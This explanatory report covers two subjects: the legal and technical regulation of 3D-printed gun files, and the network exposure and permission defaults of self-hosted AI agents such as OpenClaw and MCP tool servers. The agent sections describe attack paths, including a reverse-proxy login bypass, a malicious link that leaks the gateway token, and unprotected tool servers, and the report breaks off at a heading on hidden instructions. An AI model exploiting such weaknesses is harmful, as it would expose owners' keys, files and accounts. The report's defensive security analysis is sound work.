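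## Hazards with no safe setting: 3D-printed firearm files

A file for a 3D-printed gun part has no setting that would make it safe. A printer with Marlin's fire check can still print, and a database with a password can still store records, but a gun file altered to produce nothing dangerous would be useless to almost everyone who downloads it. Unlike an AndroidAPS user who removes a dose limit, the people most at risk from a printed gun have no part in the decision to make it. The person who prints it may want it because it can hurt someone or because the police can't trace it, and would learn nothing new from a warning.

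Many people who download these files probably never harm anyone, and making a gun at home is legal in some parts of the United States. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, a law review article, counts seventeen states that regulate or ban 3D-printed firearms. Because defaults and warnings can't influence the few who intend harm, governments have tried to control the files, the sale of gun kits, the act of printing and, most recently, the printer.

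### The smaller hazard to the maker

A printed part can break and injure the person holding the gun. Publishers and makers both want to avoid this, and publishers deal with it much as other open-source projects would. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes gun files, released its designs with assembly notes, legal information and licences, according to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for a hearing in the US Supreme Court. Some of the files were plain-text "read me" documents about federal firearms law. Enthusiasts also test designs and report faults before a general release, as volunteers do with test versions of software.

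A readme is a procedure, the lowest level in the engineers' ranking of safety measures, and its effect on injuries is unknown. Testing can make a gun design less likely to fail in its maker's hands, but that also makes it more dependable for someone who means to shoot another person. Database developers don't face this problem, because closing an open database protects everyone except the attacker.

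### Federal control, 2013 to 2021

In May 2013 Defense Distributed published files for a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting controlled military data without permission. The company complied, and sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused 2–1 to let it publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that anything posted in the meantime would stay online permanently, even if the company later lost, and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records.

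In 2018 the federal government reversed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. Washington and other states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. In 2020 the government moved control of most ordinary firearms, and of the technical data about them, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, but the states considered them too weak and won another order keeping those files under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

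These disputes were all about exports. Export law applied to a Texas company's website because foreigners could visit it, but the law did little to control which Americans received a file. Several states wrote their own laws to control that.

### New Jersey's law on distributing files

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its site by the end of the month, and from August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November New Jersey made it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun or gun component. The same law forbids anyone to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make one. Defense Distributed put its files back online in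 2020 and screens out everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

The company and New Jersey argued for years over which court should hear the company's lawsuit against the state. A Texas judge dismissed the case in 2019, the Fifth Circuit revived it in 2020, and in 2021 the Texas court sent the claims against New Jersey to a court in that state. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong, but by then it could only direct the Texas court to ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused three times, and in 2023 it dismissed the suit.

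The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She did not find that gun files are such code. The company had listed its file types without explaining what each one did or communicated, and had turned down a chance to add the details. The court also rejected a claim based on the right to bear arms, because neither Defense Distributed nor its fellow plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, had alleged that the law stopped any of their members from printing a gun.

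In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. Defense Distributed's request was still pending in early December 2026.

### Kits, publishers and printers

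A "ghost gun" is a privately made firearm without a serial number. People have made them from kits of parts and with printers and computer-controlled milling machines. Since August 2022 a federal rule has required kits to carry serial numbers and sellers to run background checks, according to the campaign site Smoking Gun's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*. Challengers argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover such products, but on 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in Bondi v. VanDerStok that it covers at least some kits and unfinished parts. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the justices left room for later challenges over particular products. The case concerned physical parts, so the Court did not decide whether a file is more like a gun component or speech.

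A 2023 California law lets the state sue anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in California, with exceptions for licensed manufacturers, the armed forces and the police. On 6 February 2026 the state and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPew LLC and three individuals. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses the two organisations of distributing code for guns, for devices that convert guns to automatic fire and for illegal large-capacity magazines. CTRLPew also had a case against San Francisco's city attorney in federal court in Florida. Three weeks after California sued, the Florida judge adopted the Third Circuit's reasoning and found too little evidence that CTRLPew's code was expressive.

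New York was the first state to pass a law aimed at 3D printers themselves. Its budget act, signed on 27 May 2026, created crimes for printing guns and began a process that could require every 3D printer sold in the state to refuse to print gun parts. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a working group of experts has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, no rules are required until it decides otherwise.

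California's law, AB 2047, became much weaker before it passed. The June 2026 version required the state's justice department to write standards by September 2028, banned the sale of printers without blocking from December 2029, and made it a crime to disable the blocking with intent to make firearms. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that the version enacted on 26 September makes state rules depend on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. If ASTM publishes one, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations. If it has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. ASTM had no such standard when the amendment appeared, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. A standard published just before the deadline might not lead to state rules until mid-2031.

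| Measure | Whom it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal kit rule | Sellers of kits | Upheld in 2025, with challenges over particular products still possible |
| New Jersey's 2018 law | People who print guns or distribute files | In force, with a request for Supreme Court review pending |
| California's 2023 law on files | Publishers | In force, with the suit against two publishers under way |
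| New York's printing crimes | People who print guns | In force since 25 August 2026 |
| New York's printer law | Makers and sellers of printers | No duty to block until the state writes rules |
| California's AB 2047 | Sellers of printers | No duty to block until ASTM publishes a standard and the state acts on it |

### Are the files speech?

Defense Distributed's case for First Amendment protection has five steps:

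1. The files convey information about physical objects, as blueprints do.
2. Creating and passing on information is speech.
3. Putting the information into code makes no difference, because people who understand code use it to exchange ideas.
4. A file makes nothing by itself. Someone has to supply a machine, material and judgement.
5. A law against distributing the files therefore restricts speech, and the state must justify it.

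The claim that all information is speech rests partly on a remark in a 2011 Supreme Court case about the sale of prescription records. Krause replies that the remark was not part of that ruling, and points to cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products, comparable to a compass, even though charts are full of information. The European Union's new liability rules also count digital manufacturing files as products.

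The company bases its claim about code on Junger v. Daley, a 2000 Sixth Circuit decision about encryption software. The court compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause answers that playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without communicating an idea to anyone. If all code were protected because it can communicate, even a law against distributing ransomware would need special justification.

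Defense Distributed has a stronger argument when it says that the files don't cause harm on their own. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that a user's momentary action in running a DVD-unlocking program did not turn the program's function into speech. Making a gun takes more than a momentary action, so more human choice is involved between the file and the harm. How much more depends on the file, though. The company's own complaint described some of its files as "ready for insertion" into a printer and others as design models that were not.

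The two sides also disagree about when a court should consider what the code does. Under Junger, the code counts as speech from the start, and its function matters later, when the court weighs the state's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the publisher must first show that the particular use of the code expresses something. To decide whether it does, the court considers the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it communicates.

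Even if the company won this point, it could still be barred from publishing. The Second Circuit treated the DVD program as speech but upheld the ban on it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. New Jersey might defend its law in the same way.

Each position is persuasive only for some files. A readme about gun law is plainly speech, and New Jersey's law doesn't restrict it. A machine-ready file sent to a stranger who only wants to print it is much more like a firearm part. Design models that engineers can study and edit are the hard case, and Krause expressly left them undecided.

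### What police recoveries show

Police in the United States sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to the Associated Press report *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The Supreme Court's opinion in VanDerStok puts the 2021 figure at more than 19,000. Some of the increase may reflect police forces learning to recognise and report these guns.

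The federal report did not specify how many of the guns were printed. Kits probably account for most of the rise, because they were sold openly during its steepest part and required no printer, but that is an inference. State figures have the same gap. California's police seize about 11,000 ghost guns a year, according to CalMatters (2026), but that total doesn't show how many were printed.

Growth in recoveries slowed around the time the federal kit rule took effect, from an average of about 86 per cent a year between 2017 and 2021 to about 20 per cent a year between 2021 and 2023. In 2024 the Associated Press, citing court papers, reported that numbers had levelled off or fallen in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore.

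The timing fits the rule, but other changes happened around the same time. California passed its own restrictions in 2022. Los Angeles sued Polymer80, a leading kit maker, which agreed in 2023 to pay $5 million and stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. Violent crime also fell across the country, which would reduce recoveries of every kind of gun. But a gun may turn up years after someone built it, so the 2023 count includes guns from before the rule and may understate its effect. Tracking ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns, in states with and without their own kit laws, would help separate these causes.

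Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored AB 2047, has figures for printed guns alone. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June bill, quotes Everytown's finding that recoveries rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The data come from twenty cities, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026). The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of guns, because a rise from 10 to 110 and a rise from 1,000 to 11,000 are both 1,000 per cent. Recoveries would also appear to rise if police began to record printed guns separately.

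The number of printed guns can rise sharply while the total number of ghost guns falls. In an invented example, a city recovers 1,000 ghost guns in one year, 20 of them printed, and 700 a few years later, 220 of them printed. Printed guns have risen by 1,000 per cent, while ghost guns as a whole have fallen by 30 per cent. Some people may have switched to printing because kits became harder to buy, but even if they account for all the extra printed guns, the city still recovered 300 fewer ghost guns.

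### Did removing files reduce access?

No one seems to have counted how many people could get gun files before and after a site removed them. The history suggests the orders delayed or redirected distribution more than they stopped it. Defense Distributed reports millions of downloads from its releases in 2012–2013 and 2018. When the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2016, the files the company had removed in 2013 were still on foreign file-sharing sites. In 2018 the company switched from downloads to mailing the files for a few months.

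A file is harder to withdraw than a kit. A kit seller has to make, store and ship each unit, so a court order against one large seller stops kits from reaching buyers. A file can be copied and passed on with almost no effort, and the original publisher can't control the copies any more than a software developer can control forks of a project.

Removal could still have some effect, because it makes files harder to find for someone with only a passing interest and can cut people off from corrections and advice. New Jersey's law also led a major publisher to screen out residents without a licence. The state could measure whether that mattered by comparing what share of the guns recovered in New Jersey and in neighbouring states were 3D-printed, before and after 2018, although buyers and files can both cross state borders. The plaintiffs did not allege that the law stopped anyone from printing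 a gun, but this is weak evidence either way because it may only reflect how their lawyers chose to argue the case.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

A blocking system has to recognise a gun part before the printer makes it. The June version of California's bill described two main approaches. In one, the printer's firmware checks every job it receives. In the other, the check is in the slicer, the program that turns a 3D model into instructions for the printer, and the printer accepts jobs only from that program. Both compare the job with known gun designs and look for modified versions. New York's law allows the state to keep a library of gun designs, including scans of seized guns, and to share it with printer makers under safeguards.

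Everytown told California's senators that the detection technology "already exists". New York's legislators were less certain, and their law provides for the possibility that it isn't feasible. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that detection could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. Many individual gun parts are tubes, blocks and levers that also occur in harmless machines.

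Even a small error rate would cause many false alarms, because gun parts must be a tiny fraction of what people print. The figures below are invented and assume a million print jobs, 100 of them gun parts, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of those parts.

| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | Gun parts blocked | Harmless jobs blocked | Share of blocked jobs that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
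| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

A user whose bracket or hinge is blocked by mistake has a good reason to look for a way around the block. False alarms may have led manufacturers to switch off fire protection for a similar reason. The June bill required the state to set acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed gun parts, and it prohibited any standard that required catching every gun part.

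Evasion is a separate problem from accuracy. The California Rifle & Pistol Association, which opposed the bill, argued that skilled people could use altered files or open-source alternatives, or buy a printer in another state. That is plausible for anyone determined. California exempts printers already in use, and Lieb quotes an industry figure of more than three million printers worldwide. Many of them can run firmware their owners built.

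Preventing owners from replacing the firmware would make the block harder to remove, but it would also have stopped the owner of an Anet A8 from installing firmware with a fire check. The slicer design would similarly restrict owners by tying each printer to one approved program. To limit this, the June bill required the state to consider designs compatible with open-source software, provided they were as hard to defeat as the others.

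A block that skilled people can avoid might still stop some of the people it is meant for. Everytown's examples include a 14-year-old arrested by Santa Rosa police for making a ghost gun with a 3D printer. A teenager like that might give up if the family printer blocked the job. Another example is a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished guns, who had clearly put in a lot of effort and might have looked for another way to make them. No one knows how many people belong to each group, or what any detector's error rate would be across the full range of things people print. New York's working group could measure the error rate before the state writes any rules by running candidate detectors on a large public collection of harmless designs and on the state's library of gun files.

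## Network exposure of self-hosted AI agents

Unlike a gun file, a self-hosted AI agent can have several safe settings. OpenClaw, the best-known agent, shipped with an important one already on. On an ordinary computer, its gateway listened only on the loopback address by default, a protection that MongoDB's developers took years to give every user. Yet about a week after OpenClaw became popular, more than 20,000 copies were reachable from the public internet.

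### What OpenClaw connects

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program as a weekend project called Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to 24 November 2025. The AI company Anthropic objected to the name, a pun on its language model Claude, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw two days later. By then the project had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a week, according to its announcement of the final name. It had passed 360,000 stars by late April.

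Four parts of the system matter for exposure. The gateway runs all the time on the owner's machine and passes messages between the other parts. The owner gives orders through a messaging account, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A language model, often rented from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, decides how to carry them out. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine also stores the keys and passwords for these services, often in unencrypted files.

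An intruder who gets into the gateway can do more damage than one who gets into a typical open database. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) found that the gateway would return the stored keys and the full chat history to anyone who had passed its login. The intruder could also send the agent orders.

### How a private gateway became public

A gateway that answers only its own machine is inconvenient for someone who rents a server or wants to reach the control page from elsewhere. The project recommended an encrypted tunnel for this. Some owners instead used a reverse proxy, a program that receives web requests from outside and passes them to another program, usually on the same machine. The combination failed like this:

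1. A stranger on the internet sent a request to the proxy.
2. The proxy opened its own connection to the gateway. Both programs ran on the same machine, so this connection came from the loopback address.
3. The proxy added a line giving the stranger's real address, but the gateway disregarded it unless the owner had listed the proxy as trusted.
4. The gateway handled the stranger as a local user, which could let them skip the login and pair a new device without the owner's approval.

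These owners had kept the safe default, so the gateway still listened only on loopback. The proxy cancelled that protection, much as NewsBlur lost its protection when it moved a database into a container.

The gateway also required no authentication if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. Fogel and Cohen date the fixes for both problems to 26 January 2026. The proxy fix, orlyjamie and Steinberger's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, makes the gateway check for the line that a proxy adds. If the line is there and the proxy is not on the owner's list, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local, and it refuses the connection if authentication is off. To fix the second problem, the developers made authentication compulsory by default and removed the "none" mode, which had let owners run the gateway without it.

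The compulsory login is the stronger of these protections, because the proxy fix works only when the proxy adds the expected line. Traffic from a simpler relay that forwards it unchanged would still look local. The fix also left the same mistake in an optional plugin called BlueBubbles, which trusted loopback connections until version 2026.2.12, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-29613*.

OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the current behaviour:

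| Situation | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Listens only on loopback, and still requires a login |
| Container | Listens on every address, and requires a login |
| Network access set up without a login | Refuses to start |
| Proxy on the same machine that the owner has not listed | Rejects its requests |
| Blank password, or an example copied from the documentation | Refuses to start |

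The gateway will not start without a login, which ties network access to authentication, as RavenDB's developers planned for their database. This matters most in containers, where the gateway no longer listens only on loopback by default. If the owner publishes a container's port on the host computer, traffic to that port can also bypass ordinary firewall rules, because Docker, the usual container program, routes it differently. The owner may therefore believe that the firewall blocks a port that is open.

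Many of the OpenClaw settings that weaken security have names that begin with "dangerously", so anyone who copies one from an online guide sees a warning in the name itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether this warning discourages people from using the settings.

### A flaw that no setting could fix

Another early problem affected gateways that nobody outside could reach. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), published on 1 February, every OpenClaw version before 2026.1.29 took a gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent the owner's token. The attack needs some action by the user, and the record rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

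OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the advisory on GitHub, describes how an attacker could obtain the token, change the gateway's settings and run commands on the owner's machine if the owner clicked a malicious link. Listening only on loopback did not help, because the owner's browser made the connection. In the corrected version, the owner has to confirm a new gateway address first.

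Other accounts disagree about the cause. Ying and colleagues blame the gateway's lenient treatment of loopback connections. They call the flaw "ClawJacked", as do Li, Shu and colleagues. The official record and the advisory both describe a program that accepted an address without checking it, which is a different mistake from the one involving proxies. Neither mentions lenient treatment of loopback connections or uses the name "ClawJacked".

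This was a bug fixed by a new version, rather than a hazard left to configuration. It also shows a limit of exposure counts, because even owners of completely private gateways were at risk until they updated. An attacker with a list of exposed gateways could not use this flaw to take them over in bulk, and CISA's assessment in the official record classes the attack as not automatable.

### What the scans counted

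Published counts of exposed OpenClaw gateways range from about 21,000 to more than 600,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it may have missed copies that already used the name OpenClaw. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* cites a figure of more than 30,000 from the security company Bitsight. That figure covers 13 days and may include machines that were online for only part of that time.

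SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other firms' security, issued its report on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company had found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses. By 12 February, three days later, the company's count had more than tripled to above 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). OpenClaw was spreading fast, but the count probably also rose because the scan was still finding machines.

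*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports 63,070 OpenClaw instances for 31 March, based on a search of Censys' data. This is the most recent count with a date and a published method. At about the same time, VentureBeat reported 500,000 instances. Claw Times repeats that figure without explaining whether it includes all installations or only exposed ones.

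Two larger, undated figures come from a public "watchboard" of exposed gateways. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* gives 250,586, and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives 605,904. The watchboard records whether each instance is active, so its totals may include machines that have since gone offline.

| Date (2026) | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
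| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with the earlier names | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Instances seen during the period | Cruz |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12 February | over 135,000 | Later figure from the same company | Constantinescu |
| Late March | 500,000 | Not explained | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Programs identified as OpenClaw on four ports | CyberDesserts |
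| Undated | 250,586 | Watchboard entries | AI Insight Log |
| Undated | 605,904 | Watchboard entries | fanweixiao |

CyberDesserts compares its March figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53 per cent in six weeks, as owners responded to the publicity. The comparison is weak evidence of a fall because the two companies use different scanners. Censys' own figures nearly tripled between January and March, but its method changed too. The January search covered web pages on any port, while the March search covered only four ports and would have missed most gateways behind a proxy on the standard web port. A rise is still more plausible than a fall. The program's GitHub stars more than tripled over the same two months, so the number of exposed gateways may have grown with its popularity.

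About half of the machines in the March count were on three Chinese cloud services: roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. If many of these services' customers started from an installation prepared by the cloud company, each company could protect thousands of future servers with one change to that installation, as Cloudflare did for websites with its configuration.

### Reachable, open and compromised

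These totals don't measure how many gateways a stranger could control. Censys found that most of the gateways it could reach required a token. Similarly, only about 2 per cent of reachable MongoDB servers were open in 2026.

The one published attempt to separate open OpenClaw gateways from protected ones left most of them unclassified. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found more than 1,800 control panels through Shodan. According to HackingPassion, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell in between. Depending on how the rest are counted, the open share could have been anything from under 1 per cent to about 97 per cent.

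Attackers were certainly looking for open gateways. Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that was first probed within minutes and later received attempts to read credentials and run commands, but two-thirds of that traffic came from a single address. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, also describes a run of probes for OpenClaw and other AI tools that began on 10 March and appears to come from one source. CyberDesserts counted 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March. The monitoring company GreyNoise classed about a third of them as malicious, but other programs also use that port.

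There is much less evidence of successful attacks. SecurityScorecard "correlated" 549 (1.4 per cent) of the 40,214 OpenClaw instances it counted with earlier breach activity. This does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, because the breach could have happened before the owner installed the program or involved another machine at the same address.

Claw Times describes a seller who offered access to a chief executive's computer and mentioned that its owner was using OpenClaw. The agent had kept its notes in unencrypted text files, which would have made the access more valuable. But the seller was offering access to the whole computer, and nothing in the account indicates that it was gained through an exposed gateway.

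No published account seems to trace a confirmed loss to an exposed OpenClaw gateway, but losses may still have occurred. The attackers who wiped MongoDB servers left ransom notes that researchers could count. Someone who copies a key from an agent leaves no such evidence, and the owner may notice only an unexpected bill, if anything.

### Did the new defaults reduce exposure?

The changes of 26 January did not alter where a gateway listens, so they cannot explain any fall in the number of reachable gateways. They should have reduced the share of reachable gateways that were open, but nobody has published that share for dates both before and after the changes. Censys found most gateways protected five days afterwards, but O'Reilly's unclassified panels give no useful figure for comparison.

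The share of installations that are exposed is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw. If VentureBeat's figure of 500,000 covered every installation, the 63,070 that Censys could reach would be about one in eight. But the watchboard's larger count of exposed gateways would then exceed the total number of installations.

The effect must have been weaker at first because many owners were slow to update. In February, 78 per cent of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's data still ran versions released under the earlier names, according to HEAL Security. Those versions lacked the fix for the malicious link, though some may already have had the compulsory login, which arrived three days before the final change of name.

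For owners who do update, the login requirement is harder to avoid than MongoDB's local-only default was. An old MongoDB settings file could carry the open configuration into a new version, but if an OpenClaw owner has never set a token, the upgraded gateway refuses connections until they do. The change therefore very probably closed many open gateways, though this can't be confirmed from the published counts. The watchboard records the authentication status of every instance. If its entries also identified the version, a much lower share of open instances among versions released after 26 January would be good evidence that the new default worked.

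### Tool servers

Agents also depend on other programs that may be exposed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server offers an agent tools such as a database search or a command line. Nobody can reach the server over the network if it runs as a program on the user's own computer, but if it runs as a web service, anyone on the internet can use its tools unless it checks who is connecting. The protocol makes OAuth, a standard for logging in and granting limited access, optional.

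Two studies report very different rates of missing protection on such servers, but they measured different things. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers running on the internet and found that 91.8 per cent did not use OAuth. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of servers in the protocol's public registry and flagged 9.57 per cent for accepting network connections without authentication.

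| | Padilla | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Servers studied | Running on the internet | Listed in the public registry |
| Number examined | 414 of 640 confirmed | 14,353 of 21,643 listed |
| Method | Sent requests to each server | Searched source code, contacted no servers |
| Problem counted | No OAuth | Code that accepts network connections without authentication |
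| Result | 91.8% | 9.57%, or about 6.8% after correction |

Kraishan's correction allows for false alarms. Of 42 flagged cases checked by hand, 30 were real, or 71 per cent. Multiplying 9.57 per cent by 0.71 gives about 6.8 per cent. Because so few cases were checked, the true share could lie between 56 and 83 per cent, which would put the corrected figure between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent. Kraishan treats corrected figures as lower bounds because they leave out problems that the search missed.

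The studies' results differ mostly because they include different kinds of server. In the registry, 36 per cent of version records give a web address for the server, while 73 per cent offer a package to install, which often runs only on the user's machine. A server that runs only there normally needs no login of its own, so including it lowers the percentage of the registry affected by the flaw without making the servers on the internet any safer. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 servers, of which 750 run on the internet and 680 of those have no login. The flaw would affect 6.8 per cent of the registry but 91 per cent of the servers that a stranger can reach.

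The studies also count different problems. A server protected by a secret key but not OAuth still falls within Padilla's 91.8 per cent. Some servers may be public on purpose, such as one that searches a product's manual. Kraishan's search could flag a server even if its operator has put a login in front of it, because that login would not appear in the code.

Padilla's result is more relevant to exposure, but it does not measure the share of servers that an attacker could exploit. The 414 tested servers are a small part of the more than 21,000 MCP endpoints that Censys had detected by May, and Padilla found candidates partly through developer sites and directories rather than by random sampling. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6 per cent had disappeared three days later. Some were probably experiments with nothing valuable behind them.

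Others were dangerous. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands without access control. The tests on the 414 found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to reach private databases and internal networks.

Kraishan found that more popular servers, measured by stars, were only slightly less likely to have a serious problem. A server can also change after a user installs it. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their web address to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol does not alert existing users to such a move.

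The protocol's local mode gives much the same protection as a loopback default, and a developer can lose that protection just as easily. Hosting services such as Vercel and Railway give each server a public address without requiring a login. A developer who moves a tool from a laptop to one of these services must add a login to prevent anyone who finds the address from using the tool.

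## Permissions of self-hosted AI agents

A login keeps strangers out of an agent's gateway with almost no inconvenience to the owner. Limiting what the agent itself may do is harder, because each limit removes part of what the owner installed it for. For example, blocking an agent from opening email prevents it from leaking messages but also from answering them.

The access an agent needs depends on the task. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, released in August 2026, gives two examples. In one, the agent watches an inbox for emails from a school and sends its owner, a parent, a Telegram message about homework. This requires access to one inbox and one way to reach the owner. In the other, the owner's brother texts to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the owner's email and replies to him. This requires access to the owner's old emails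 and permission to write to other people on the owner's behalf.

### What OpenClaw allows by default

The defaults below come from OpenClaw's documentation of July 2026 and from the security notes for version 2.0, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026).

| Setting | Default | Safer choice | Main cost | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Run tools in a container | The agent loses the owner's files and programs | Deleted files, stolen keys |
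| Commands | All run without approval | Approval, a list of allowed commands, or none | The owner must be available, or the agent can do less | Destructive commands |
| Files | Most file tools can leave the agent's folder | Only the agent's folder | The agent can't find other documents | Leaked or altered documents |
| Credentials | OpenClaw's own store is unencrypted | An outside password manager or vault | Another service to set up and maintain | Stolen keys |
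| Senders | The owner approves each new one | A fixed list | Very little | Orders from strangers |
| Add-ons | The owner consents to each external plugin | A fixed list of plugins | Slower to add features | Malicious code |

A sandbox restricts what a program can read, change or connect to. OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in one, usually a Docker container, so that a mistaken command can't delete the owner's files. The tools then work in a separate folder, and the owner decides whether they may also read or change the agent's normal one. OpenClaw blocks some folders from being connected to the container, including those that usually hold keys for remote logins and Amazon's cloud. The sandbox does not protect accounts that the agent can still use, so an agent with permission to send email can still send an embarrassing one.

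OpenClaw's sandbox was optional in both May and July. In a passage about work sent to other machines, the August notes still describe running commands directly as the default. OpenClaw corrected one misleading behaviour. In February, if the sandbox was off, a command that the owner had directed to it ran on the ordinary computer instead. By May, OpenClaw refused to run such a command.

According to langcraft-flux's *Security & Permissions*, a third-party guide, two main settings control which commands the agent can run and when it must ask first. The first allows no commands, only those on a list, or all of them. With the second, the agent always asks, asks only about commands not on the list, or never asks. By default, the agent can run any command without asking.

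A list of allowed commands can restrict an agent less than it appears to. If the list includes Python, the agent can do anything it can write a Python program to do, so OpenClaw also has an option to require approval for code typed directly into commands like Python. The developers describe approvals as a way to keep the agent to what its owner intends, and recommend a sandbox or a separate machine as a firm barrier.

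Version 2.0 added four permission modes, which an owner can choose for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. Existing sessions without a mode kept their previous permissions.

The file settings are inconsistent. The tool that applies patches can change only the agent's own folder by default, but the tools that read, write and edit files can work outside it unless the owner restricts them. Restricting them does little to protect documents unless the owner also limits commands, because an agent allowed to run any command can use one to read or delete a file that its file tools can't reach.

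Early versions of OpenClaw kept the agent's keys in one unencrypted file that any add-on could read, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. Version 2.0 introduced a store for "protected" and "agent-readable" values. OpenClaw can insert a protected value into a request to an approved website without showing it to the language model. An agent-readable value goes to the agent's commands, which can print it or send it elsewhere.

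The store is still unencrypted and relies on the computer's file permissions. Encryption would help if someone stole the disk, but the gateway has to decrypt a key to use it, so a malicious add-on inside the gateway might still obtain it. Auth0, which sells login services, also argues for better control over delegated access rather than encryption. Keeping a key away from the model is more useful against a misled agent, but OpenClaw can do this only for certain encrypted web requests made by commands on the gateway's own machine. An owner who turns on the sandbox loses this protection for commands that run in a container.

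OpenClaw's rule about who can message the agent is strict by default and causes little inconvenience. If a stranger messages the agent, OpenClaw replies with a code, which expires after an hour, and ignores the stranger until the owner approves the request. Everyone the owner approves shares the agent's access to tools, so a friend who can message it may be able to make it read the owner's files.

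### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

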